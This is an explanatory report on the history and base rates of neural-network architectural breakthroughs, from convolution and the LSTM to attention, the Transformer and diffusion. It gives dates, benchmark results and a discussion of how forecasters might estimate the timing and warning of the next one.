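# Architectural breakthroughs in machine learning: how often they come, how suddenly, and with what warning

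## What counts as an architectural breakthrough

A neural network's architecture is the set of parts that make up its computation and the way information passes between them. Researchers propose new architectures all the time, and most make no difference outside the papers that describe them. A few have reshaped the field, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. An architectural breakthrough is a new architecture that displaced the leading one in at least one major field of use, or that became a standard part of later leading systems. Forecasters study past breakthroughs to judge when the next might come and how much warning there would be. Safety researchers care about this because a method for monitoring one kind of network may not work on another.

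### Networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights, or parameters), adds up the results and passes one number on. The units form layers, and each layer usually takes its input from the one before. To train the network, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this thousands or billions of times. Backpropagation, the standard way of finding those directions, works backwards from the output through the layers.

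*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes a network that read the digits of American zip codes. It took an image of 16 by 16 pixels as input and had ten output units, one per digit, with four layers in between. After thirty passes through 9,840 training digits, which took about three days on a workstation, it got 3.4% of 2,707 unseen digits wrong. The network's architecture is the way its units were connected. A unit in the first layer took its input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels, and 576 such units, spread across the image, shared the same 26 weights, so together they detected one small pattern wherever it appeared. This arrangement, called convolution, left the network with 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate numbers to learn.

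The error rate on those unseen digits is a simple benchmark, a fixed task with a score that lets people compare systems. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is the other important number. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer and reported both. Its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and scored 28.4 on an English-to-German translation benchmark in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier score was 26.36, from a combination of several models that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

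### Architecture, training method, data and scale

A benchmark score can rise without a change in architecture. For the zip-code reader, collecting more images of digits would change the data. Using a different rule for adjusting the weights would change the training method, and adding more units of the same kind would change the scale. Only rewiring the network, say by connecting every unit to every pixel, would change the architecture.

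A better model in a given year is weak evidence of a better architecture, because compute and training methods also change. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review. That is about four million times the compute of the larger 2017 Transformer. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the same review by the German technology site heise, describes a growing emphasis on post-training, the refinement of a model for particular tasks after its main training run.

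The cleanest evidence of an architecture's effect comes from experiments that hold everything else fixed. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of image networks with the same depth, the same number of parameters and practically the same compute. One network in each pair had residual connections, which add the input x of a few layers to their output F(x), giving y = F(x) + x, so those layers need to learn only the difference between y and x. In networks with 34 layers, residual connections cut the error on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 28.54% to 25.03%. With 18 layers, they cut it only from 27.94% to 27.88%. An architecture's effect can therefore depend on the size of the network.

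In other cases, the architecture's contribution is harder to separate from the learning algorithm's. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) presented the LSTM as a new architecture with a learning algorithm suited to it, and both contributed to the result.

### How the definition decides the answer

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander listed the landmarks that led to modern language models: neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the Transformer (2017), learning from human feedback (2022), and chain of thought with test-time compute (2024). Learning from human feedback is a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer further training. Chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, which uses extra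 computation each time the model runs. Neither requires a new architecture, and "modern deep learning" is a combination of designs, hardware and data.

Of Alexander's four landmarks since 2010, only the Transformer is clearly an architecture. Counting it alone instead of all four lowers the rate up to 2026 from one every four years to one in sixteen, and raises the time since the last event from two years to nine. A mixed list is reasonable for Alexander's question, which is about new paradigms in general (his own estimate of the wait for another one as big as the Transformer starts from 2017). But a rate taken from that list would be misleading for architectures.

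### A selection rule and two lists

To make the strict list, a proposal must change the computation that runs when someone uses the model, and it must have displaced the leading approach in a major field as a design in its own right. The broad list relaxes both conditions to include components that became standard inside other designs, along with a few borderline cases. Each entry in either list has the date of the paper that put the idea in the form later work adopted, even if an earlier version exists.

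| Entry | First published | List | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1989 | Strict | Whole design |
| LSTM | 1997 | Strict | Whole design |
| Variational autoencoders | December 2013 | Broad | Mostly training framework |
| Adversarial networks | June 2014 | Broad | Mostly training framework |
| Attention | September 2014 | Broad | Component |
| Diffusion | March 2015 | Strict | Training framework and generation procedure |
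| Residual connections | December 2015 | Broad | Component |
| Mixture-of-experts layers in large networks | January 2017 | Broad | Component |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Strict | Whole design |
| Recurrent depth | July 2018 | Broad | Variant of the Transformer |

This report dates convolution to *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), although the same group acknowledged a resemblance to the neocognitron, an earlier layered network with a different learning method. The LSTM added a protected memory to networks that process a sequence step by step, with gates that control what enters and leaves that memory. The Transformer dropped step-by-step processing and used attention to connect all positions in a text directly.

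Diffusion is the least clear case on the strict list. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues added noise to data in many small steps until its structure was gone, then trained a model to reverse each step, so that it could turn pure noise into a new sample. They used ordinary layered networks for the reversal and noted that many other function-fitting techniques would work. Under a narrow definition of architecture, diffusion is a training method, and it would be defensible to leave it out and keep the strict list to three.

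The case for putting diffusion models on the strict list, and leaving variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks on the broad one, is that diffusion changes the computation done when a trained model is used. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) trains an encoder, which turns each example into a range of possible codes, jointly with a decoder, which rebuilds the example from a code. The paper presents this as an estimator and a learning algorithm. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains a generator, which makes samples out of random noise, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. The paper calls this a framework, and the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that any differentiable system could serve as the generator or the discriminator. After training,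 the decoder or generator produces a sample in one pass through an ordinary network, while a diffusion model has to run its network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

The same argument would also apply to chain of thought, because a language model that writes one runs its network many more times before it answers. One could distinguish the two by saying that language models already produced text in a loop, a piece at a time, and chain of thought only makes the loop longer, while diffusion is designed around the loop. That distinction is fairly weak, so anyone who draws a conclusion from the strict list should check that it still holds without diffusion.

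The remaining entries fit the term "architecture" better, but they are parts or variants of other designs. Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation networks, which had to encode a whole sentence in one fixed-length vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that computes, for each word it produces, a new weighted average over all positions in the source sentence. This raised the BLEU score on English-to-French from 17.82 to 26.75, but an older phrase-based system without a neural network still scored higher on the same test, at 33.30.

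Residual connections are on the broad list because they improved convolutional networks rather than replacing them. Szegedy (2016), in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, added them to a rival family of image networks and found that the networks trained much faster but were only slightly more accurate. Residual connections later spread well beyond images, and the Transformer has one around every sub-layer.

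A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each input. The output is a weighted sum, y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x), and the computer can skip every expert whose gate value G is zero. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledged in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that the idea goes back to 1991, but they made it work inside very large networks. With four experts active at a time and roughly constant compute, a language model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than one with only four experts.

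Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times on each piece of text. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Transformer's stack of different layers with one block that repeatedly refines its own output. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) points out that this lets the number of steps vary when the model runs. On a set of twenty question-answering tasks, the average error fell from 15.2% for a standard Transformer to 0.23%, but the gain in translation was a modest 0.9 BLEU. Of the ten, recurrent depth has the least settled claim to being a breakthrough, and much depends on how one interprets the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

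Some of the ten entries build on others. The Transformer contains both attention and residual connections, and recurrent depth modifies the Transformer. Eight of the ten first appeared between December 2013 and July 2018, a cluster that an average rate over the whole period does not show.

### What a forecaster asks

A forecaster who has a list of breakthroughs wants to know how often they come, how large a jump each one brings, and how visible each one is beforehand.

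A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases or periods, and the reference class is the set of cases treated as comparable. The strict list gives four architectural breakthroughs in the 37 years from 1989 to 2026, or about one every nine years. The broad list gives one every three or four years. Neither figure is more correct, because they answer different questions. The strict figure rests on only four cases, so a single disputed entry matters. Without diffusion, it would be one every twelve years.

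A useful measure of a breakthrough's size is its discontinuity, which is how far it jumps above the earlier trend on a stated measure, expressed in years of past progress. If benchmark scores had been rising by one point a year and a new system scored five points above the trend, that would be a five-year discontinuity. Warning time runs from the first sign clear enough to act on until the new architecture is used in a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its day). Even a large jump can have a long warning time if the idea was published years earlier.

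The lists mislead most about visibility, because they include only ideas that later succeeded. In the translation results that Vaswani and colleagues compiled, the convolutional system ConvS2S had already beaten Google's recurrent system, 25.16 BLEU to 24.6, with less than half the training compute. A better score with less compute looks like an excellent sign of a coming breakthrough, and the Transformer showed it too. But ConvS2S was a false alarm, meaning a proposed architecture that showed promising signs but did not displace the leading one.

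A list of successes alone can't show whether an early sign predicts success, because that also depends on how many failures had the sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 of 10 successful architectures had it. If 80 of 100 failures also had it, then 8 of the 88 proposals with the sign succeeded, or 9%, the same rate as for all 110 proposals, so the sign is useless for prediction. If only 10 of the failures had it, the rate is 8 of 18, or 44%. The list also has no entries after 2018, which may be partly because architectures from 2024 or 2025 have had little time to displace anything.

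## Dating the advances: convolutional networks and LSTM

Convolution and the LSTM are the two oldest entries on the strict list, and both took a long time to become important. Each has at least three key dates: when someone published the idea in usable form, when it first produced a result that should have persuaded outsiders, and when it became the default in a major field. Understanding how the two designs work makes the gaps between those dates easier to explain.

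### How convolution works

A convolutional layer applies a filter, a small grid of weights, to an image. The computer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, and its large values mark the places where the image matches the filter.

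For example, applying a filter with the weights (−1, 1) to each neighbouring pair in the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 gives the sums 0, 1, 0, 0, −1. The 1 marks the edge where dark turns to light, and the −1 marks the edge where light turns to dark. If the bright patch moved, the two marks would move with it. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, which lets them detect combinations of edges, such as corners. Between its convolutional layers, the zip-code reader of Le Cun and colleagues also had layers that replaced each block of four neighbouring values with their average, since the exact position of a stroke matters little and varies from writer to writer.

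The first layer of the zip-code reader shows how much reusing weights reduces the number to be learned. The layer had four feature maps of 576 units each, or 2,304 units in total, and the image with its blank border measured 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels. The extra 1 in each bracket below counts the bias, a constant that each unit adds to its sum.

| Wiring of the first layer | Calculation | Weights to learn |
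|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees every pixel | 2,304 × (784 + 1) | 1,808,640 |
| Each unit sees a 5 × 5 patch, with its own weights | 2,304 × (25 + 1) | 59,904 |
| Each unit sees a 5 × 5 patch, and all units in a map share weights | 4 × (25 + 1) | 104 |

With fewer than 10,000 training digits, a network with 1.8 million weights in its first layer alone could easily memorise the examples instead of learning what a 7 looks like. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, add that a fully connected network ignores which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect how well the network learns.

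### From the neocognitron to reading cheques

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) already described most of this design. The network had planes of cells that shared the same input weights but took input from different positions, and these planes alternated with layers that tolerated small shifts. Fukushima based it on a proposal about the visual cortex by the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel.

The big difference was in how the network learned. When a pattern appeared, the procedure selected the cells that responded most strongly, strengthened the connections that had made them respond, and made the same change to every other cell in the same plane. The procedure never used the right answers, so it did not steer the network towards features that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The main test used five digits, 0 to 4, each shown 20 times. With all ten digits the network worked only after careful tuning,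 and Fukushima suspected that it needed more planes than his computer's memory could hold.

Backpropagation supplied the missing learning method. In earlier work on digits, people chose the weights in the first few layers by hand, but the network of Le Cun and colleagues learned all of its weights from labelled examples. When the network rejected 9% of the handwritten digits as doubtful, which a postal service could send to a person, its error rate on the rest was 1%.

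Convolutional networks found a commercial use in reading cheques. Banks considered a machine worth having once it could read half of all cheques with under 1% errors and leave the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the 1998 system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%, while its predecessor had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a bigger convolutional recogniser trained on more data, and to the rest of the system, which used the grammar of written amounts to rule out impossible readings. Several American banks had been using the system since June 1996, and it was reading millions of cheques a day.

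By the mid-1990s convolutional networks had a profitable use, but most computer vision researchers still ignored them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, as saying that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, received no deep learning entries in its first two years.

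One obstacle was computing power. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports that until 2007 the only way to program a graphics chip (GPU) was to express a calculation as a series of drawing operations, and that by 2009 convolutional networks ran about a hundred times faster on GPUs than on ordinary processors. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used that speed to train large networks in days instead of months, and set records on three benchmarks of small images. Their biggest architectural change from the 1998 design was max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block instead of the average.

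Later in 2011, networks of this kind won a contest for recognising traffic signs, a year before the result that most histories treat as the turning point. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives the human error rate on the test signs as 1.19%. The networks made about half as many errors as people and a sixth as many as the best method without a neural network, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), an account from the winning team.

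### What AlexNet added

That result came from AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer slid 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving four pixels at a time. Training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs, which lasted five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, the same type of card that Cireşan and colleagues had used. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each.

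The ImageNet contest scores top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. The usual comparison, AlexNet's 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%, slightly overstates the gap because the 15.3% entry had extra training data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the official report, lists AlexNet at 16.4% using only the contest's data. That entry averaged five networks, and a single one scored 18.2%. Of the 10.9-point lead, 8 points therefore came from one network trained on the contest's images, 1.8 from averaging five networks, and 1.1 from using extra data and adding two more networks to the average.

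It is harder to say how much of the 8 points is due to convolution. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of some of their additions separately. Making neighbouring filters compete reduced top-5 error by 1.2 points, doubling the number of filters by using a second GPU reduced it by another 1.2, and overlapping the pooling blocks reduced it by 0.3. Adding these gains together is crude, since they may interact, but it suggests that a network without them would have had an error of about 21%, still five points lower than the runner-up's.

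Other ingredients resist this kind of subtraction, because a network of that size would have been impractical without them:

- **Rectified linear units** output max(0, x) instead of following an S-shaped curve. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster. If AlexNet had slowed down by the same factor, its training would have taken about a month.
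- **Random crops and mirror images** gave 2,048 versions of each photograph. Without them, the network overfitted badly, meaning that it fitted peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones.
- **Dropout**, a technique from 2012, switched off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with probability one half at every training step. It also reduced overfitting, at the price of roughly doubling the number of training steps.

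Convolution was at least as essential. The first layer had 96 × (11 × 11 × 3 + 1) = 34,944 weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have needed about 44 billion, or 175 gigabytes at four bytes each. A fully connected network could use far fewer units, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of how many weights this old idea saved. Depth mattered too. Removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised top-1 error (the share of images where the single best guess is wrong) by about 2 percentage points, although each held only around 1% of the weights.

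The architecture that won in 2012 was therefore mostly 23 years old, but the hardware, data and training tricks had changed. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. That may slightly overstate ImageNet's importance, since convolutional networks on GPUs had already beaten people at recognizing traffic signs without it. But recognizing traffic signs is a much narrower problem than recognizing 1,000 kinds of object, and no experiment cleanly separates the contributions of hardware, data and training tricks.

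The rest of the field switched quickly. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did by 2014. Object detection, where a system must also find each object in the picture, lagged slightly. The 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. By 2017 the winning entry's classification error had fallen to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

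### Why plain recurrent networks forget

The LSTM solved a problem with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. For a single unit, the state is hₜ = f(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ), where xₜ is the new input, w and u are weights, and f is an S-shaped function that keeps the result within a fixed range. In principle hₜ can hold information from far back in the sequence, but it is difficult to train the network to use that information.

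Backpropagation calculates how an early input contributed to a late error by going back through every step in between. Each step multiplies the error signal by the weight w times the slope of the activation function f at that step. Sepp Hochreiter worked out the consequences in a 1991 thesis, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber summarised six years later. For the usual S-shaped function the slope is never more than 0.25, so the signal shrinks at every step unless w is at least 4. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. With w = 2, each step multiplies the signal by 0.5 at best, which leaves about a thousandth of it after 10 steps and about 10⁻³⁰ after 100. The signal can also grow. A factor of 1.1 per step makes it almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and learning becomes unstable.

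The obvious fixes do not work. Larger weights push the unit towards the flat ends of its activation curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate amplifies recent and distant signals equally, so the distant ones stay just as small relative to the recent ones.

### How the LSTM remembers

Making the factor exactly 1 does work. This requires a unit that feeds its state back to itself without squashing it, using a fixed weight of 1, so that new information is added to the old. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this a constant error carousel. By itself it does badly on most tasks, because the same input weight has to let relevant information in and keep irrelevant information out, and there is a similar conflict at the output. They solved this by adding gates, which are units that multiply whatever passes through by a value between 0 and 1.

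| Part of the cell | Equation (1997 version) |
|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Uᵢyₜ₋₁) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(Wₒxₜ + Uₒyₜ₋₁) |
| Cell state | sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · g(Wₛxₜ + Uₛyₜ₋₁) |
| Output | yₜ = oₜ · h(sₜ) |

Here σ is the S-shaped function, g and h are squashing functions with a wider range, and the W's and U's are the weights that training adjusts. Each gate receives the current input and the network's previous outputs, so it can learn to open for some inputs and stay shut for others.

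Suppose a network has to store the first symbol of a sequence until step 100. At step 1 the candidate value g is 0.8 and the input gate is at 0.9, so the cell stores 0.72. For the next 99 steps the input gate stays at 0.001. Even if the candidate is 0.5 every time, the irrelevant inputs add only 0.05 in total, and the cell ends at 0.77. At step 100 the output gate opens to 0.95, and with tanh as h, the cell outputs about 0.61. An error at step 100 travels back through the cell to step 1 at full strength, because it is multiplied by 1 at every step. The 1997 learning algorithm is designed to drop the paths that run back through the gates, where the signal could still shrink or grow. The input gate has to close tightly, because at 0.01 instead of 0.001 the irrelevant inputs would have added 0.5, over two-thirds of the original memory.

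This cell has no way to erase anything. In a long stream without a clear beginning or end, the state can keep growing until the output saturates. Felix Gers, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins fixed this in 1999 and 2000 by adding a forget gate fₜ, which changes the cell equation to sₜ = fₜ·sₜ₋₁ + iₜ·g(Wₛxₜ + Uₛyₜ₋₁). A forget gate below 1 makes the signal shrink again. Over 99 steps, a gate at 0.99 leaves 37% of the signal, and one at 0.9 leaves 0.003%. Unlike a plain recurrent network, though, the LSTM can learn when to keep its state and when to erase it.

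### From artificial tasks to products

In 1997, the evidence for LSTM came entirely from artificial data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps and solved tasks that no earlier recurrent network had solved. One task required the network to remember an early symbol until near the end of a string. An older method succeeded only sometimes, after about 100,000 training sequences, while LSTM always succeeded, usually after about 10,000.

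Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had also found that many popular tests of long memory were too easy. Picking weights at random until a network worked solved several of them faster than the algorithms researchers had proposed. That made the harder tasks a better demonstration of LSTM's memory, but someone working on speech or translation in 1997 would still have had little reason to switch to LSTM.

The LSTM's first prominent practical wins came in handwriting recognition contests in 2009. The forget gate helped, and so did a 2006 training method called connectionist temporal classification, which lets a network learn from a line of writing and its transcript without anyone marking where each letter starts. In speech recognition, Alex Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep LSTM network in 2013 that reached a record 17.7% error on TIMIT, a small benchmark of spoken sentences.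 Google put LSTMs into its voice search in 2015. According to *LSTM*, an online history of the 1997 paper, they reached the mainstream of translation research in 2014, 17 years after the paper, and Google's translation service in 2016. The Transformer began to displace them in 2017.

Faster chips and larger collections of speech and text probably mattered at least as much as the changes to the method. But there is no breakdown of the LSTM's gains like the one for AlexNet, so the relative importance of these factors is mostly a matter of judgement.

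### Choosing the dates

"First convincing result" depends on who needed convincing, so it makes sense to date each field separately.

| Architecture and field | Idea | First convincing result | Dominance or wide use | Missing in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, digits and cheques | 1989 | 1989 | 1996 | Larger training sets, a complete cheque-reading system |
| Convolution, photographs | 1989 | 2012 | 2013–2014 | Labelled photographs, programmable GPUs, better training methods |
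| LSTM, speech | 1997 | 2013 | About 2015 | Forget gate, training without aligned labels, data and computing power |
| LSTM, translation | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | Data and computing power, a way to turn one sequence into another |

Several of these entries could reasonably be different. The traffic-sign contest would move the convincing result for convolution in vision to 2011, though it evidently convinced few people, since AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Dating the idea to the neocognitron would make the wait for dominance in vision 33 years instead of 24. For cheque reading alone, the wait was seven years. The LSTM's wait in speech was about 18 years from the 1997 paper. Counting from Hochreiter's 1991 thesis would make it 24, but the thesis mainly explained what was wrong with existing networks and did not yet offer a working replacement.

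## Dating the advances: attention, the Transformer and diffusion

An LSTM has to store everything it will use later in a state of fixed size. Attention removes that limit. The network keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every word it has read, and retrieves information by taking a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that depend on what it is currently computing. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, and the Transformer dropped the recurrent part in 2017. Diffusion developed over roughly the same period, mostly through the work of different researchers, and took longer to produce impressive results.

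### How attention works

In the version that Vaswani and colleagues used, the network computes three vectors for each word. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information the word can supply, and the value is the information itself. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and each key has d numbers, then

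Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results, so a large score means a good match. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Multiplying these weights by V gives the weighted average of the values.

This example uses the sentence "Mary hurt herself" and invented numbers, with two numbers per vector. The query for "herself" is (2, 1), and the keys and values are as follows.

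| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.734 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.088 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.178 | (2, 2) |

The output for "herself" is 0.734 × (10, 0) + 0.088 × (0, 10) + 0.178 × (2, 2), or about (7.7, 1.2), which is mostly information about Mary. The other two words have their own queries, and the computer can work out all three outputs at once because none of them depends on another. A model that writes text must not use later words, so during training it sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each output is then an average over the current word and earlier ones.

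Dividing by √d matters more when the vectors are long. The Transformer's keys have 64 numbers. If the numbers in the queries and keys were random, with mean 0 and variance 1, the raw scores would have a standard deviation of √64 = 8. Two words whose scores were one standard deviation apart would get weights in a ratio of e⁸, or almost 3,000 to 1. Nearly all the weight in the average would go to a single word, and almost no error signal would get through the softmax during training. Dividing the scores by 8 would reduce the ratio to 2.7 to 1.

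### Attention before the Transformer

The 2014 translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues still depended on recurrence. One recurrent network processed the source sentence in both directions and produced a vector for each word, and another generated the translation. Attention connected them by using a small neural network to score how well each source vector matched the second network's current state. The Transformer later used a dot product for this scoring. When the 2014 network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", its attention weights skipped two words to match "zone" with "Area", then moved back through "Economic" to "European".

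Attention helped most with long sentences. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50 BLEU, while one without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 17.82. Much of the older phrase-based system's remaining lead came from the networks' vocabulary, which was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, an attention network trained for longer scored 36.15, slightly above the phrase-based system's 35.63.

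Other researchers soon confirmed the benefit. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), attention added 2.2 BLEU to a German-to-English system. Switching to a product for the match score and adding dropout gained another 2.7 BLEU, but the system still fell short of the best one at the time.

The next step was self-attention, where the words of a text attend to other words in the same text. Three papers from 2016 and early 2017 used it in different ways:

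- Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, replaced the LSTM's single memory cell with one memory slot per word. At each new word, the network used attention to decide which earlier slots to draw on. On a standard language-modelling test, perplexity fell from 115 for an ordinary one-layer LSTM to 108. The network still had to read one word at a time.
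- Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, got rid of recurrence altogether. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their basic model matched the 86.3% accuracy of the network of Cheng and colleagues with about a ninth of the parameters, and adding self-attention raised accuracy to 86.8%.
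- Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, put self-attention on top of an LSTM and took several weighted averages of each sentence, so that each could pick out a different aspect. On a set of Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 62.0% for a plain LSTM to 64.2%.

The 2016 model of Parikh and colleagues is the closest to the Transformer. It could process all the words in parallel. One of its four authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the project that produced the Transformer. But the 2016 model only compared pairs of short sentences, and its basic version ignored word order. It was far from obvious that the same approach could produce good translations.

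### The 2017 translation result

The Transformer has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, each with six layers. Every encoder layer applies self-attention and then passes each word separately through a small two-layer network. The decoder layers add a second attention step, which draws on the encoder's output much as the 2014 network did. Since attention alone ignores word order, the Transformer adds sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. It also runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, because a single average tends to blur different kinds of relation between words.

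On English-to-German translation, the larger Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, 2.0 points above the best earlier ensemble (several models combined) and 2.4 points above the best earlier single model. Training took 3.5 days on eight P100 graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues assumed that each chip sustained 9.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so the training compute was 8 × 302,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

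The smaller model is arguably more impressive. It scored 27.3, 0.9 points above the earlier ensemble, after training for 12 hours using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a twenty-third of the ensemble's training compute.

The English-to-French result is less clear because the paper gives the larger model's score as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but as 41.0 in the text. The best earlier ensemble had scored 41.29, so the lower figure would put the Transformer slightly behind it, though the Transformer used about a fiftieth of the compute. The smaller Transformer scored 38.1, below several older systems.

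Experiments with variants of the smaller model give some idea of which parts mattered. On a separate development set, using one attention head instead of eight reduced the score from 25.8 to 24.9. Removing dropout, by then a five-year-old training trick, reduced it to 24.6. Learned position markers worked about as well as the sine and cosine pattern. No variant restored recurrence while keeping everything else fixed, so the experiments do not measure the effect of removing it, which was the biggest change.

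### From translation to GPT-3

In 2017 the evidence for the Transformer came mainly from translation, plus a respectable result in parsing English grammar. It spread to the rest of language processing in 2018. OpenAI's GPT, from June, kept only the decoder and was trained to predict the next word. Google's BERT, from October, kept only the encoder and was trained to fill in hidden words. Researchers trained each network on a large body of ordinary text, then adapted it to many tasks with a little extra training.

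GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the larger translation model of 2017, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. By then nearly all leading language models were Transformers, partly because the Transformer makes better use of additional computing power than the LSTM does.

### Was the Transformer one step or several?

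Forecasters disagree about whether the Transformer was a single leap or the last of several smaller steps. The answer affects how surprising the next architecture is likely to be.

The Transformer can be seen as a leap because no series of small adjustments, each of them useful, leads to it from the fully connected networks of earlier decades, just as nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. On this view, researchers search among distinct designs, and sometimes a very different one performs best.

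Those who see several steps think this comparison is wrong, because the Transformer's immediate predecessor was the LSTM with attention. Residual connections dated from 2015 and self-attention from 2016, and the 2017 paper itself combined several ideas, including multiple heads and scaled scores. Language models' perplexity also seems to have fallen fairly smoothly over time, with no obvious jump when the Transformer arrived, though the slope may have changed. Predictable improvement with scale did not begin with the Transformer either, since researchers had found similar regularities in LSTMs by the end of 2017.

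People on the other side reply, reasonably, that almost any invention looks gradual in hindsight. The car has a long line of ancestors, but the horse, the best personal transport before it, is not among them, so someone who watched only the leading technology would not have seen the car coming. A new technology may also start out worse than the old one and take over when it becomes slightly better. Performance then looks continuous even though the design has changed abruptly.

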